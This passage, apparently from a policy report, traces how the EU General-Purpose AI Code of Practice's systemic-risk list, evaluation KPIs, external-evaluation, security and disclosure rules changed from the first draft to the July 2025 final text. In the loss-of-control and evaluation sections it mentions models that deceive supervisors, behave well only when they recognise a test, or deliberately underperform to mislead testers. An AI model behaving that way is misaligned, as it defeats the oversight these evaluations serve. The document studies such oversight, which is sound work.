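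The table compares the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (both Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), Digital Watch's copy of the third draft, and the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

| Risk | Draft 1, November 2024 | Draft 2, December 2024 | Draft 3, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
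|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
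| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Conditional | Example |
| Privacy | May add | Must consider | Conditional | Example |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Must consider | Conditional | Example |
| Environmental harm | May add | Must consider | Conditional | Example |
| Concentration of power | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Example |

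Draft 1 allowed signatories to add further risks. Draft 2 committed them to considering a second list of risks. Under draft 3, they had to add a risk only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The final text requires signatories to search for further systemic risks, drawing on the same kinds of risk as examples.

The code had two tiers of risk from the start, as Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional* points out, though Corporate Europe Observatory dates the split between mandatory risks and a lower tier to draft 2. Draft 2 strengthened the lower tier by replacing permission to add those risks with a duty to consider them.

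### Same names, different contents

The chairs can change what firms have to look for under an entry without renaming it. Draft 1 listed automated AI research as its own entry because it could greatly speed up AI development and lead to unpredictable models. The final text puts it under loss of control, as models that autonomously create or improve other AI. A model that speeds up AI research under close human direction would have counted in draft 1, but it now counts under loss of control only if it could cause people to lose control.

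The manipulation risk changed more. In draft 1 it included disinformation, election interference, loss of trust in the media and the oversimplification of knowledge. *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025) notes that draft 2 no longer mentioned disinformation by name but still covered election interference. Draft 3 defined manipulation as distorting people's behaviour so that they make a harmful decision, particularly over several turns of conversation. Risks to democratic processes moved to the lower tier.

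This is some evidence that drafters prefer risks that firms can measure. An experimenter can have people talk to a model and record what they decide, but nobody can easily measure how much one model has reduced trust in the media. But the final text widened the entry again. It covers the distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour, includes attempts to influence large populations, and mentions harm to democratic processes.

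### The criteria in draft 2

In draft 1, the chairs asked participants which criteria should decide whether a risk is systemic. Five weeks later they published their own, in three groups:

- **From the AI Act's definition:** the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities and has a significant impact.
- **From the nature of the risk:** the harm could happen quickly, set off further harm, be hard to reverse, or come from a small number of people or events.
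- **From practice:** major international frameworks recognise the risk, providers can assess it, and earlier work has shown that this is possible.

Two of the practical criteria for putting a risk on the list explicitly considered whether it could be assessed. A risk is "assessable at the level of model providers" if methods for assessing it exist "or can reasonably be developed" and a provider can assess it meaningfully. It is "established practice" if providers, scientists or others have shown that "aspects of the risk can be assessed". The chairs added that a provider might sometimes be able to assess a risk but not reduce it.

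These were considerations to weigh together, with no rule that a risk had to meet all of them. The chairs had also published most of the list before they published the criteria, so the criteria may partly describe choices they had already made. Even so, each entry on the list in draft 2 can be compared with them:

| Risk | Can a provider assess it? | Had earlier work shown how? | Fast, hard to reverse or caused by a few people? |
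|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber offence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | Partly | For persuasion, less so for elections | Sometimes |
| Loss of control | Only some aspects | Only some aspects | Yes |
| Illegal discrimination | Yes in the model, less in products built on it | Yes | Rarely |

**Cyber offence** meets the criteria most easily, because a firm can let a model attack an isolated computer system and see whether it gets in. For **CBRN risks**, a firm can compare how well beginners plan laboratory work with and without the model's help. It can't test an attack, so it has to estimate how much that help would matter in a real one. **Manipulation** is similar, since an experiment may show that a model persuades people without showing that it could change an election result.

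**Loss of control** is the hardest to assess. A firm can test whether a model can copy itself, carry out AI research or deceive a supervisor in a staged situation, but these tests show little about whether the model would resist control in use. A good result is ambiguous, because a model might behave well only when it recognises a test. In draft 3, the chairs included a model's ability to recognise that it is being evaluated in their list of possible sources of risk.

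Loss of control meets the criteria only because the chairs worded them generously. Methods for assessing a risk need not exist yet if someone can reasonably develop them, and earlier work need only have assessed "aspects" of the risk. Draft 2 also invoked the precautionary principle, the EU's rule for acting before the science is complete, especially for risks that can't yet be fully assessed with the available data. Loss of control would have been the first risk removed if the list had depended on how well each risk could be assessed.

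Discrimination was easier to assess. A firm can give a model thousands of pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare its recommendations. The test is cheap and repeatable, and it directly examines one way the model could cause harm. It doesn't show how a recruitment product built on the model will behave, because the product may add its own instructions and data. The chairs listed discrimination in the same draft, so they evidently thought it met their criteria well enough.

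A risk could also be easy to assess and still be left off the mandatory list. Environmental harm was only in the lower tier, even though a company can measure the electricity it uses to train a model far more easily than it can measure loss of control.

In draft 3, the chairs deleted the practical criteria, including assessability, and moved discrimination from the mandatory list to the lower tier. They explained that practical considerations may change and may depend on each signatory's circumstances. They kept the criteria about speed, reversibility and small groups of actors, which fit catastrophes much better than they fit discrimination.

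### Google, Microsoft and the third draft

In papers for EU member states, Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk, and the next draft made it optional. Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation doesn't establish whether the chairs saw these requests, but the chairs met member-state representatives during the drafting, and the companies could also make the same request in written comments or at the provider workshops.

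For each of the four mandatory risks, draft 3 required providers to define measurable levels of danger, including at least one they considered unacceptable, but this became optional for other risks. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, adds that outside assessors only had to examine the risks the provider had identified. Assessors therefore had no duty to ask why a provider had left out discrimination.

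Critics called the lower tier optional, and the chairs encouraged this reading by describing it as risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". The measure itself was a little stricter. It required a provider to select any other systemic risk that was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But the provider would judge for itself whether a risk met both conditions, as Article 19's representative complained to Corporate Europe Observatory.

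### The dispute over fundamental rights

In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), sixteen organisations and individuals, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, Article 19 and the children's rights group 5Rights, objected to the downgrading of fundamental rights, especially protection against child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The charge of downgrading fits discrimination better than it fits this material, which had never been on the mandatory list.

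The letter quotes the chairs' explanation, published alongside draft 3, that they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on a type of safety framework that "many companies are already using". A safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if a model reaches a threshold. The letter's signatories replied that existing frameworks weren't a suitable measure of what the law requires. They had looked at nine frameworks the chairs cited, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and found that only one made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. Google's and Meta's, among others, left out bias and discrimination.

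On 25 March 2025, eight of the AI Act's negotiators, including Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's leads, also wrote to Commissioner Virkkunen. Meyer reports that they said making these assessments voluntary "was never the intention" of their agreement and called the reinterpretation "dangerous, undemocratic". Marietje Schaake, one of the chairs, acknowledged the letter's strong position on the law's scope and promised to engage with everyone while drafting the final version. The Commission reserved its position. After meeting with the AI Office that week, Benifei expected improvements.

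Companies disagreed about whether the list should centre on catastrophes. Hugging Face, whose platform hosts openly shared models, objected to the list from the beginning. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on draft 1, the company warned that work on the listed categories would take resources from risks with better recent evidence behind them. In later comments, it also criticised the mandatory list in draft 3. This disagreement doesn't make Google's and Microsoft's lobbying any less relevant.

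### Why did discrimination come off the list?

*Industry pressure* fits the timing. The companies asked for a specific change in their comments on draft 2 and got it in draft 3. They also had a plausible motive largely unrelated to the cost of testing. A company can often report that its model is too weak to help someone build a weapon, but rarely that it has no bias. Draft 2 covered *illegal* discrimination, so a bad result might also have helped someone bring a legal case. This motive would fit the prediction that firms resist legal exposure more than expense, although neither company is known to have given this reason.

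The chairs may have been readier to agree because they worried that firms wouldn't sign. The civil society letter refers to "huge pressure to minimise the Code", and Tech Policy Press reports that someone at a March workshop for civil society described a need to reduce requirements on AI companies so that Europe wouldn't miss out on innovation. These accounts are evidence of general pressure during the drafting more than of a particular decision.

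In draft 3, the chairs gave the wording of the AI Act as one of two reasons for changing the list. They said they had sharpened it to cover risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models, a phrase in Article 3(65). Bias is an awkward fit for this phrase, because a simple program for sorting job applications can discriminate too. Draft 2 had already attributed discrimination to a model's "propensities", or tendencies, rather than its capabilities.

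CDT calls this reading too narrow and offers several arguments:

- Recital 110 of the Act names harmful bias and discrimination among the systemic risks that general-purpose models could pose.
- Providers must report serious incidents, which include breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. It would be odd to require reports on harm that providers never had to look for.
- The most advanced models reach many people through the products built on them, so they can greatly enlarge a familiar problem.
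- Some bias may depend on capability after all. A study that CDT cites found that larger models could understand African American English better and yet be more prejudiced against it.

The Act's negotiators also argued that the chairs had confused whether a model falls under the strict rules with which risks its provider must then assess. A model's capabilities help decide whether the rules apply. The negotiators held that once they do, the provider must assess every systemic risk the model poses, including risks to fundamental rights.

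The definition's wording weakens their case, because it says that the *risk* must be specific to high-impact capabilities. The recital supports their case, but a recital can only help interpret an article, not replace it. The dialect study is perhaps the best answer, because it suggests that some discrimination passes the chairs' test, which then needn't be disputed. One study of one dialect doesn't establish this for bias in general, but it would justify asking providers to check.

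The legal explanation also fits the timing poorly. The phrase was in the Act all along, and the chairs had included it among their criteria in draft 2 while keeping discrimination on the list. Their reading changed between December and March, and the companies' comments or the AI Office, which gave the chairs legal advice, may have changed it. The AI Office had noted in draft 2 that the list might belong in its own guidelines, because systemic risk had to mean the same thing for every provider, signatory or not. This suggests that the Office was already uneasy about leaving the definition to a code.

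The chairs' other reason was that some of the risks they had moved, though serious, were "better addressed" by other laws and by the AI Act's rules on AI systems, the products built on models. In hiring, for example, the harm depends on how an employer uses the model, and the company that sells the recruitment tool can test the finished product under realistic conditions.

CDT finds large gaps in these other rules. A product containing an advanced model may fall outside the AI Act's high-risk categories. Only public bodies and some private ones must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The DSA's duty to assess risks applies to very large platforms and search engines, so it doesn't cover a company that only develops models. The maker of a recruitment tool may also be unable to correct bias that comes from the underlying model, and draft 3 didn't require the model's provider to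 share its measures for detecting bias.

The Ada Lovelace Institute compares models to car engines, which regulators hold to separate safety standards instead of relying on checks of each car. The comparison is useful, but tests of a model can't replace tests of a product, just as a sound engine doesn't make a safe car. The stronger objection is that the chairs didn't apply the argument consistently. Cyber offence and manipulation stayed mandatory, even though their danger also depends on the tools and instructions that people add to a model.

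The chairs' own priorities may explain why the list emphasises catastrophic risks. Draft 1 was written before the companies had seen any draft, and four of its six entries concerned weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. CDT (2024) complained at that stage that the taxonomy favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over evidenced risks to fundamental rights. The criteria about speed and irreversibility also favour catastrophic risks. But the same chairs included discrimination in two drafts, so their priorities better explain why catastrophic risks stayed on the list than why discrimination was dropped when it was.

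The companies' safety frameworks link several of these explanations. If the drafters model the code on them, it will cover the same risks without any company having to lobby for that. Leading firms already had written policies on catastrophic risks, so these risks could stay in the code with little extra work for the firms, as the bargaining theory predicts. But a company may test for bias and still leave it out of its safety framework, because it wrote the framework for dangers that might stop a release.

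Most likely, the frameworks and the chairs' own concerns kept catastrophic risks on the list, and the phrase in Article 3(65) gave the chairs a defensible reason to grant a request from large companies. It isn't possible to say whether they would have dropped discrimination without that request. A simple preference for risks that firms can measure doesn't explain the outcome well, because the chairs dropped discrimination even though methods for testing bias already existed, and they kept the risk that firms found hardest to test.

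### What the final text requires instead

The final text didn't restore discrimination to the mandatory list, but it gave firms more to do than draft 3 had. Under Measure 2.1, every signatory with a model in scope must assess the four specified risks and also search for others. For discrimination, the search would go roughly like this:

1. **List possible risks.** The firm starts from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It draws on a set of examples that includes non-discrimination. It must also take into account what is known about its own and similar models, reports of incidents, and relevant information from the AI Office or the Act's scientific panel.
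2. **Analyse each one.** The risk must meet all three conditions in Article 3(65), including that it is specific to high-impact capabilities. Other characteristics count in its favour, such as growing with the model's capabilities or reach. The firm also looks at sources of risk, and discriminatory bias is on the list of these.
3. **Decide.** If the firm concludes that discrimination is a systemic risk of its model, it must develop scenarios for how the harm could happen, analyse the risk and determine whether it is acceptable, as it would for biological weapons. If not, this part of the work ends.

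A provider might find that its new model favours some applicants over others, but no more than its older and much weaker models did. It could then conclude that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and assess it no further. That conclusion would be harder to defend if the bias had grown with the model's abilities, as in the dialect study.

The search is compulsory, but the provider largely controls the result. Signatories tell the AI Office which processes they used, so an official can check whether a firm carried out the search. Checking whether the firm reached the right answer is much harder, because the code gives no threshold for when a risk counts as "specific" to advanced capabilities. The AI Office has one way to influence the list, which is to send a provider evidence of discrimination that the provider must then take into account.

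Lawmakers had mixed reactions to the result. The day before publication, a cross-party group sent the Commission written questions about late changes, including what it called the weakening of risk assessment (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*). Benifei was more satisfied on the point he had raised in March. In a statement quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, he said that lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, but that "model providers obtained important concessions".

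## What happened to the AI code's evaluation requirements?

A list of risks specifies what a firm must look for, but not how carefully. One firm could assess loss of control with a ten-minute quiz and another with a month of work by outside specialists, and both would have covered that risk. The chairs first tried to set a standard of care with numbers. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of December 2024, they attached "potential" KPIs to many of the measures and asked participants to comment on them. None of these KPIs reached the final text.

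### Counting documents and counting good tests

Some of the KPIs in draft 2 counted paperwork, while others tried to capture how good the tests were. These are the main examples:

| Kind | What the KPI counts | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | Commitments with a documented procedure | 100% |
| Paperwork | Identified risks with a defined level of unacceptable danger | 100% |
| Paperwork | Risk tiers with described safeguards, or a statement that none exist yet | 100% |
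| Paperwork | Evaluations with reported uncertainty | 100% |
| Test quality | Evaluations that are state of the art | 80% for the highest risk tier, 50% for lower tiers |
| Test quality | Evaluations with high internal and external validity | 75% |
| Test quality | Evaluations for the highest tier that have been reproduced | 50% |
| Test quality | Engineering hours spent drawing out the model's abilities, compared with the largest non-safety project | 75% for the highest tier, 33% for lower tiers |
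| Test quality | Research hours spent on exploratory safety research | 10%, or 0% for small firms |

A risk tier is a level of danger that the firm defines in advance, such as "the model gives a beginner substantial help with a known pathogen". The paperwork targets could all be 100% because any firm can write something under every heading. An official could check in a day whether a firm had met them, but would learn little about safety. A firm could meet the target for safeguards by writing that no safeguards exist yet.

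The targets for test quality were more ambitious and depended on how three terms were defined. A test had internal validity if its result was right for the test as the firm ran it, for instance because there were enough questions and none had leaked into the training data. It had external validity if the result also indicated how the model behaved outside the test. A method was state of the art if most AI safety researchers would accept it as one of the best indicators available, which excluded tests on which models already scored close to the maximum.

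Elicitation means drawing out a model's abilities with good prompts, tools and sometimes extra training, so that a poor score reflects the model and not careless testing. The target for this work would have been demanding. If a firm's largest commercial project took 40,000 engineering hours, the target would have been 75% of that, or 30,000 hours. But the firm could have cut the target to 7,500 hours by splitting that project into four equal ones.

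The percentages look more objective than they were, because someone first had to judge which evaluations counted as state of the art. The AI Office could list methods that weren't rigorous enough, but the firm would have made the first judgement about everything else.

### A report with twelve evaluations

Suppose a firm sends the AI Office a report with twelve evaluations, eight of them for risks at the highest tier. These figures are invented.

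| Evaluations | Number | High validity | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology quizzes (highest tier) | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Laboratory-planning trials with volunteers (highest tier) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Staged tests for loss of control (highest tier) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyber and manipulation tests (lower tiers) | 4 | 3 | Not counted |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 3 of 8 |

The validity target requires nine good evaluations out of twelve, and the firm has eight. The reproduction target requires four out of eight, and the firm has three. The AI Office would learn from the two percentages that the firm had narrowly missed both targets, which is a good reason to ask questions. It would need the table to see that the weakness is concentrated in the tests for loss of control.

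The firm can now improve its percentages without testing anything better. It could split one of the reproduced biology quizzes by topic into five shorter ones without writing any new questions, or leave the two staged tests out of the report.

| Version of the report | High validity (target 75%) | Reproduced, highest tier (target 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 of 12 (67%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| One quiz split into five | 12 of 16 (75%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
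| Tests for loss of control left out | 8 of 10 (80%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |

Leaving the tests out might break other parts of draft 2, which required adequate evaluation of each systemic risk. Splitting the quiz probably wouldn't.

An honest firm could have much the same effect. It might pay a university to reproduce the fourth biology quiz, which takes little more than the questions and access to the model, and repair the one weak test among the lower tiers. It would then have nine valid evaluations out of twelve and four reproduced out of eight. Both are real improvements, but the tests for loss of control would be as poor as before, because they were the most expensive to fix. Holmström and Milgrom's model describes this problem, except that here the neglected task is part of what is scored.

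If the code had instead required at least one reproduced evaluation for every risk at the highest tier, splitting the quiz would not have helped with compliance, and the firm would have had to work on loss of control. The example is therefore stronger evidence against these particular percentages than against numerical targets in general.

### Why the KPIs disappeared

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* proposed using several key performance indicators (KPIs) for each measure on a severe risk, and in the second draft the chairs still expected the final version to contain more detailed KPIs. In the third draft, in March 2025, they removed all of the KPIs. In Digital Watch's copy of that draft, they wrote that stakeholders "should not expect the final adopted version of the Code to contain KPIs" and that they had "sharpened" the commitments on reporting instead.

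For most of the KPIs on evaluation, the chairs' stated reason was that they were "vulnerable to specification gaming", an AI research term for when a system meets the letter of its goal but defeats the purpose. They also said that the KPIs on sharing tools might have created perverse incentives and that those on monitoring after release were inflexible. They dropped the comparison of engineering hours because it didn't suit the size and structure of many providers and wouldn't have been sufficient.

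The chairs also summarised the comments they had received, which makes it possible to separate what firms asked for from the reasons the chairs gave:

| Requirement | Objection that the chairs recorded | What the chairs did |
|---|---|---|
| KPIs for test quality | None in their notes on these measures | Removed them in draft 3, mainly because firms could game them |
| Rules on who manages risk inside the firm | "Some stakeholders" found them too prescriptive, partly because they read the KPIs as compulsory | Stated the goal in draft 3 and listed ways to meet it |
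| Six-monthly checks that the firm follows its own framework | Many stakeholders, "in particular providers", expected too much paperwork | Removed them in draft 3 |
| External evaluation | Providers said there were too few established evaluators, and feared needless burden and a hidden approval procedure | Limited it to certain cases in draft 2, then widened it in draft 3 |
| Publication of model reports | Providers called it burdensome and said it went beyond the AI Act | Allowed more redaction in draft 2 |

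Providers are on record asking for several changes, but the chairs' notes don't include a request to remove the quality targets. The notes are a summary and may have omitted one, and a company that disliked prescriptive rules in general would hardly have made an exception for these. Still, the evidence linking company requests to the changes is weaker here than for discrimination, where two companies asked for a specific change and got it.

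The twelve evaluations show that the argument about gaming is sound, but it doesn't apply to everything the chairs removed. Draft 2 also had KPIs for giving outside researchers access within 30 days of a request and for publishing model reports within five days of release. Deadlines like these are hard to game, so if gaming had been the only concern, the chairs could have kept them, perhaps as ordinary measures.

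Cost doesn't explain the pattern well either. The comparison of engineering hours was probably the most expensive KPI in the draft, but the chairs also deleted targets that a firm could meet with a few hours of writing. Each deleted KPI gave officials a simple way to show that a firm had fallen short. Firms worried about legal exposure would want the KPIs gone, but so would drafters who had come to think that the numbers measured the wrong thing. The European Commission reported at the time that the chairs wanted to balance clear commitments with room to adapt as the technology changes.

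It may also have had less legal effect than it seems. The chairs wrote in draft 3 that they had never intended the KPIs to be compulsory. On that view, a firm with 67% valid evaluations would have needed to explain the result, but it wouldn't automatically have broken the code.

### The standards in the final text

In the final text, Samwald and colleagues replaced the percentages with a standard for every evaluation in a full risk assessment. A firm must carry out such an assessment before it releases a model and again when it updates the model's report. Appendix 3 requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts:

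- **Internal validity:** the results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting, and no flaw in the method undermines them.
- **External validity:** the test is calibrated well enough for its results to stand in for the model's behaviour outside it.
- **Reproducibility:** the same data, code, techniques and conditions give consistent results, so that other researchers can check or improve on them.

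On paper this is stricter than draft 2. The invented firm could no longer have three evaluations in twelve with poor validity, because all twelve must meet the standard. But draft 2 counted evaluations that somebody had reproduced, whereas the final text requires only that they be reproducible. A firm may show this either through an independent reproduction or by giving the AI Office enough data and code to attempt one.

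Appendix 3 also sets standards for testers and their methods. Elicitation must be at least state of the art, and must at least match what a malicious user in the relevant scenario could achieve and the tools the model will probably have in use. It must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately underperforming. A firm that relies on safeguards to keep a risk acceptable must test them under attack. Testing teams need technical skill, knowledge of the field (such as biology) and adequate computing power. They also need enough time, for example at least 20 business days for most risks and types of test.

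This example may be a better use of a number than the KPIs were. A firm that allows its testers eight days doesn't automatically break the code, but an official can cite the figure and the firm has to explain itself. Draft 3 worded the same figure more weakly, as a period that "could" indicate enough time.

Draft 3's quality standard required the results a firm reported to the AI Office to be as rigorous as a paper accepted by a major machine-learning conference or a leading scientific journal. The final text keeps the scientific vocabulary but drops this comparison, which was a useful reference point. Reviewers at such venues make plenty of mistakes, but an official could have asked one whether a particular evaluation would pass.

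The firm also has to report more about its evaluations. Its model report must include all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, explain how the firm ran and scored each test, and compare the scores with human performance where that applies. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which makes at least sixty samples for the invented report. An official reading them could see, for example, that a model failed a task only because a software bug kept it from opening a file, which a percentage score wouldn't show.

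Five samples are enough to reveal a common problem but not a rare one. If a bug spoils 5% of the runs in an evaluation, the probability that at least one of five random samples shows it is

*1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23*

With fifty samples the probability rises to about 92%, so it matters a great deal whether the AI Office uses its right to ask for "a sufficiently large number" of further samples. The firm must also hand over any run that materially affects understanding of the risk, but only the firm knows which runs those are.

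### What does "state of the art" require?

Most of the standards in Appendix 3 depend on the meaning of "state of the art", which changed during drafting. In draft 2, a method qualified if most AI safety researchers judged that it did. The final text's glossary defines the phrase as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Best practice, in turn, is what the providers of the most advanced models accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risk.

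A firm therefore has to do better than the companies' shared practice. This could be demanding where academics or independent evaluators are ahead of the companies. If hardly anyone outside the companies works on a problem, it's less clear what would count as better, and an official who thinks the shared practice is poor may have little to compare it with.

The advantage over a fixed target is that the requirement rises without anyone having to amend the code. Suppose the best models answer 60% of a quiz on laboratory procedure correctly in one year and 99% the next. Evaluators can then no longer use the quiz to distinguish a dangerous model from a more dangerous one. Under the KPIs in draft 2, a firm could have kept using tests this outdated for one in five evaluations in the highest tier indefinitely. The final text requires the firm to find a better test.

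The disadvantage appears when the firm and the AI Office disagree. The firm might replace its quiz with a harder one when an official thinks it should have run a laboratory-planning trial with volunteers. Serious researchers support both methods, and the trial costs far more. The code requires the firm to keep a justification for relying on a particular state-of-the-art method and to supply it on request. But to show that the firm broke the code, the official would have to win a scientific argument, probably against people who know the model better. A KPI would have prevented that argument only if someone had already settled which evaluations counted.

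### Four requirements from draft to draft

The code's other rules on testing and openness didn't all move in the same direction. Draft 1 already had measures on outside experts, on assessment during a model's life, on mitigations and on public transparency. The later versions made them more specific, though not always stricter:

| Requirement | Draft 2 | Draft 3 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation before release | Only if the firm can't show that the model adds no risk, or lacks expertise | For every identified systemic risk from November 2025, with exceptions | For every identified systemic risk, with exceptions |
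| Re-testing after release | At least every six months | After a material change | After a material change, and a new report every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| Security goal | RAND's level SL3 | At least SL3 or equivalent | Set by the firm, but must cover non-state attackers and insiders |
| Public disclosure | Framework and model reports or similar documents, with redactions | Security details in any public copy, as far as is safe | Summaries, if necessary to assess or reduce risk |

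### External evaluation

After draft 1, some commenters asked the chairs for stricter external evaluation requirements, while others wanted external evaluation to be voluntary. Providers argued that there were too few qualified evaluators and that the measure could turn into a requirement for approval before release. Draft 2 compromised by requiring external evaluators only for risks where a firm couldn't give sufficient evidence that its model was no more dangerous than those already on the EU market, or where it lacked the expertise to do the assessment itself.

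The phrase "sufficient evidence" left much to the firm's discretion. In draft 3, the chairs required external assessment by default for every identified risk and listed what a firm had to show to be exempt. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the change because it made self-exemption harder for providers. Firms got concessions in return, including a grace period until 2 November 2025 and the right to reject evaluators who wouldn't protect their trade secrets.

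The final text has no grace period. Under Appendix 3.5, adequately qualified independent external evaluators must run evaluations for each systemic risk in addition to the firm's own, with two exceptions:

1. The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to that risk.
2. The firm fails to appoint qualified evaluators, although it started searching early (for instance with a public call open for 20 business days) and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

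To count as similarly safe or safer, a model has to meet all of these conditions:

- The firm doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the harm could happen.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks that are at least state of the art. The firm may disregard a negligible margin of error, and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
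- No known difference between the models could be reasonably foreseen to increase the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that it has increased.

The reference model must either have gone through the full assessment, with a report submitted to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the code came out on 10 July 2025. The firm must also know enough about how the model works and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

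A new flagship model will rarely qualify for the exception on every risk, since firms usually release flagships because they score higher. But the exception applies to each risk separately, so if a model is much better at coding but no better at biology, the firm could skip the external biology tests, though not the cyber ones. The allowance for minor gains is harder to enforce. A firm that releases five small upgrades and compares each with the one before might describe every step as minor, even if the fifth model is clearly more capable than the first. The conditions about known differences and other reasonable grounds should prevent this, but they depend on the firm noticing the trend.

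The exception for failed searches addresses the providers' complaint about the shortage of evaluators. It also weakens a firm's incentive to find an evaluator, particularly for loss of control, where few people have the skills. The firm must still justify the lack of an evaluator in its model report. An official can check whether the firm held a public call and how long it was open, but it's much harder to check whether the firm was right to reject the people who answered.

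Evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the firm, but their task has narrowed. Draft 3 required them to assess the systemic risk, including through model evaluations, whereas the final text only requires them to run the evaluations. An evaluator might find that a model gives a beginner useful advice on growing a virus, but the firm alone decides whether that is acceptable.

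After release, the firm must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to its model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. It may not retaliate against them if they follow certain rules, such as not misusing users' data. It may normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days. The corresponding KPI in draft 2 had a notification period of 60 days.

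### Re-testing, security and disclosure

A model can prove more dangerous than first assessed even if it hasn't changed, because people find better ways to use it or researchers find better ways to test it. Draft 2 therefore required a new assessment at least every six months. Its KPIs would have required firms to re-run all evaluations for the highest risk tier and half of those for lower tiers. In draft 3, the chairs dropped the fixed interval for model reports and required an update only after a "material change". Providers had strongly preferred this trigger for a related set of checks.

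The six-month interval returned in the final text. A firm must update its report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for a model's safety no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an update at least every six months. It can skip that update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. An update requires a new risk assessment, but the firm can reuse parts of the old one that are still appropriate, so it may not have to run every test again.

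After commenters asked for more concrete security measures, the chairs named a specific level, SL3, in draft 2. It comes from a scale by the American research organisation RAND for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards. In draft 3 the chairs kept SL3 as a minimum and required firms that expected much stronger attackers to work towards the next level, SL4.

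The final text lets each firm define its own "Security Goal", but the glossary requires every goal to cover insiders and "non-state external threats", which means attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Draft 2 had aimed SL3 at similar attackers, well-resourced groups without state backing. The appendix also lists protections, such as encrypted storage and limits on who can reach the weights, and a firm that departs from one must achieve the same objective another way. The final text is weaker mainly on attacks by states, which the goal has to cover only if the firm expects them. A firm is exempt altogether if its model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

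The public disclosure requirements steadily weakened. After providers objected to publishing their model reports, draft 2 allowed them to redact commercial secrets or publish a "model card", the summary that many firms already released with a new model, but they still had to publish something. Under the final text, a firm publishes summaries of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can remove sensitive commercial information, and it doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe or safer. The AI Office receives the full documents, with redactions only where national security law requires them.

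### Stronger or weaker?

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in July 2025 that the final chapter was the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The chapter is arguably also strict, since it applies the standard of rigour to all evaluations in a full assessment and makes external evaluation the default despite the providers' objections. It is more exact than draft 2 in places. Draft 2 required firms to report serious incidents "without undue delay", while the final text sets deadlines from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health.

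The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the safeguards in the third draft were "considerably diluted from the first draft". It meant the narrower list of risks and apparently weaker protection for whistleblowers, but parts of the final text support the same complaint, since they let the firm choose its security goal, make the first judgement on whether publication is necessary, and decide whether a search for evaluators has failed. The institute also observed that the code drew largely on what companies already did, and the final text includes that reliance in its definition of best practice.

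Both assessments can be right because the final text kept many figures for how soon a firm must act and how much material it must hand over, but almost none for how good its tests must be. An official can count days and samples, but judging the tests takes experts who can read sixty transcripts and recognise a badly designed experiment. The AI Office has to employ or find those experts. Outsiders who might have helped will often have only a summary, if the firm publishes one.

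## What have firms measured under the AI code since 2025?

Signatories send their full risk assessments to the AI Office in confidence, so outsiders have to rely on what the companies choose to publish, mostly safety frameworks and system cards. System cards are reports on a new model's tests that developers release with the model. OpenAI's documents allow the closest before-and-after comparison. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) came out in April, three months before the final code. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the public summary of the framework that the code requires. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed in September.

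| Specified risk | Framework, April 2025 | Framework under the code, May 2026 | Published results for GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
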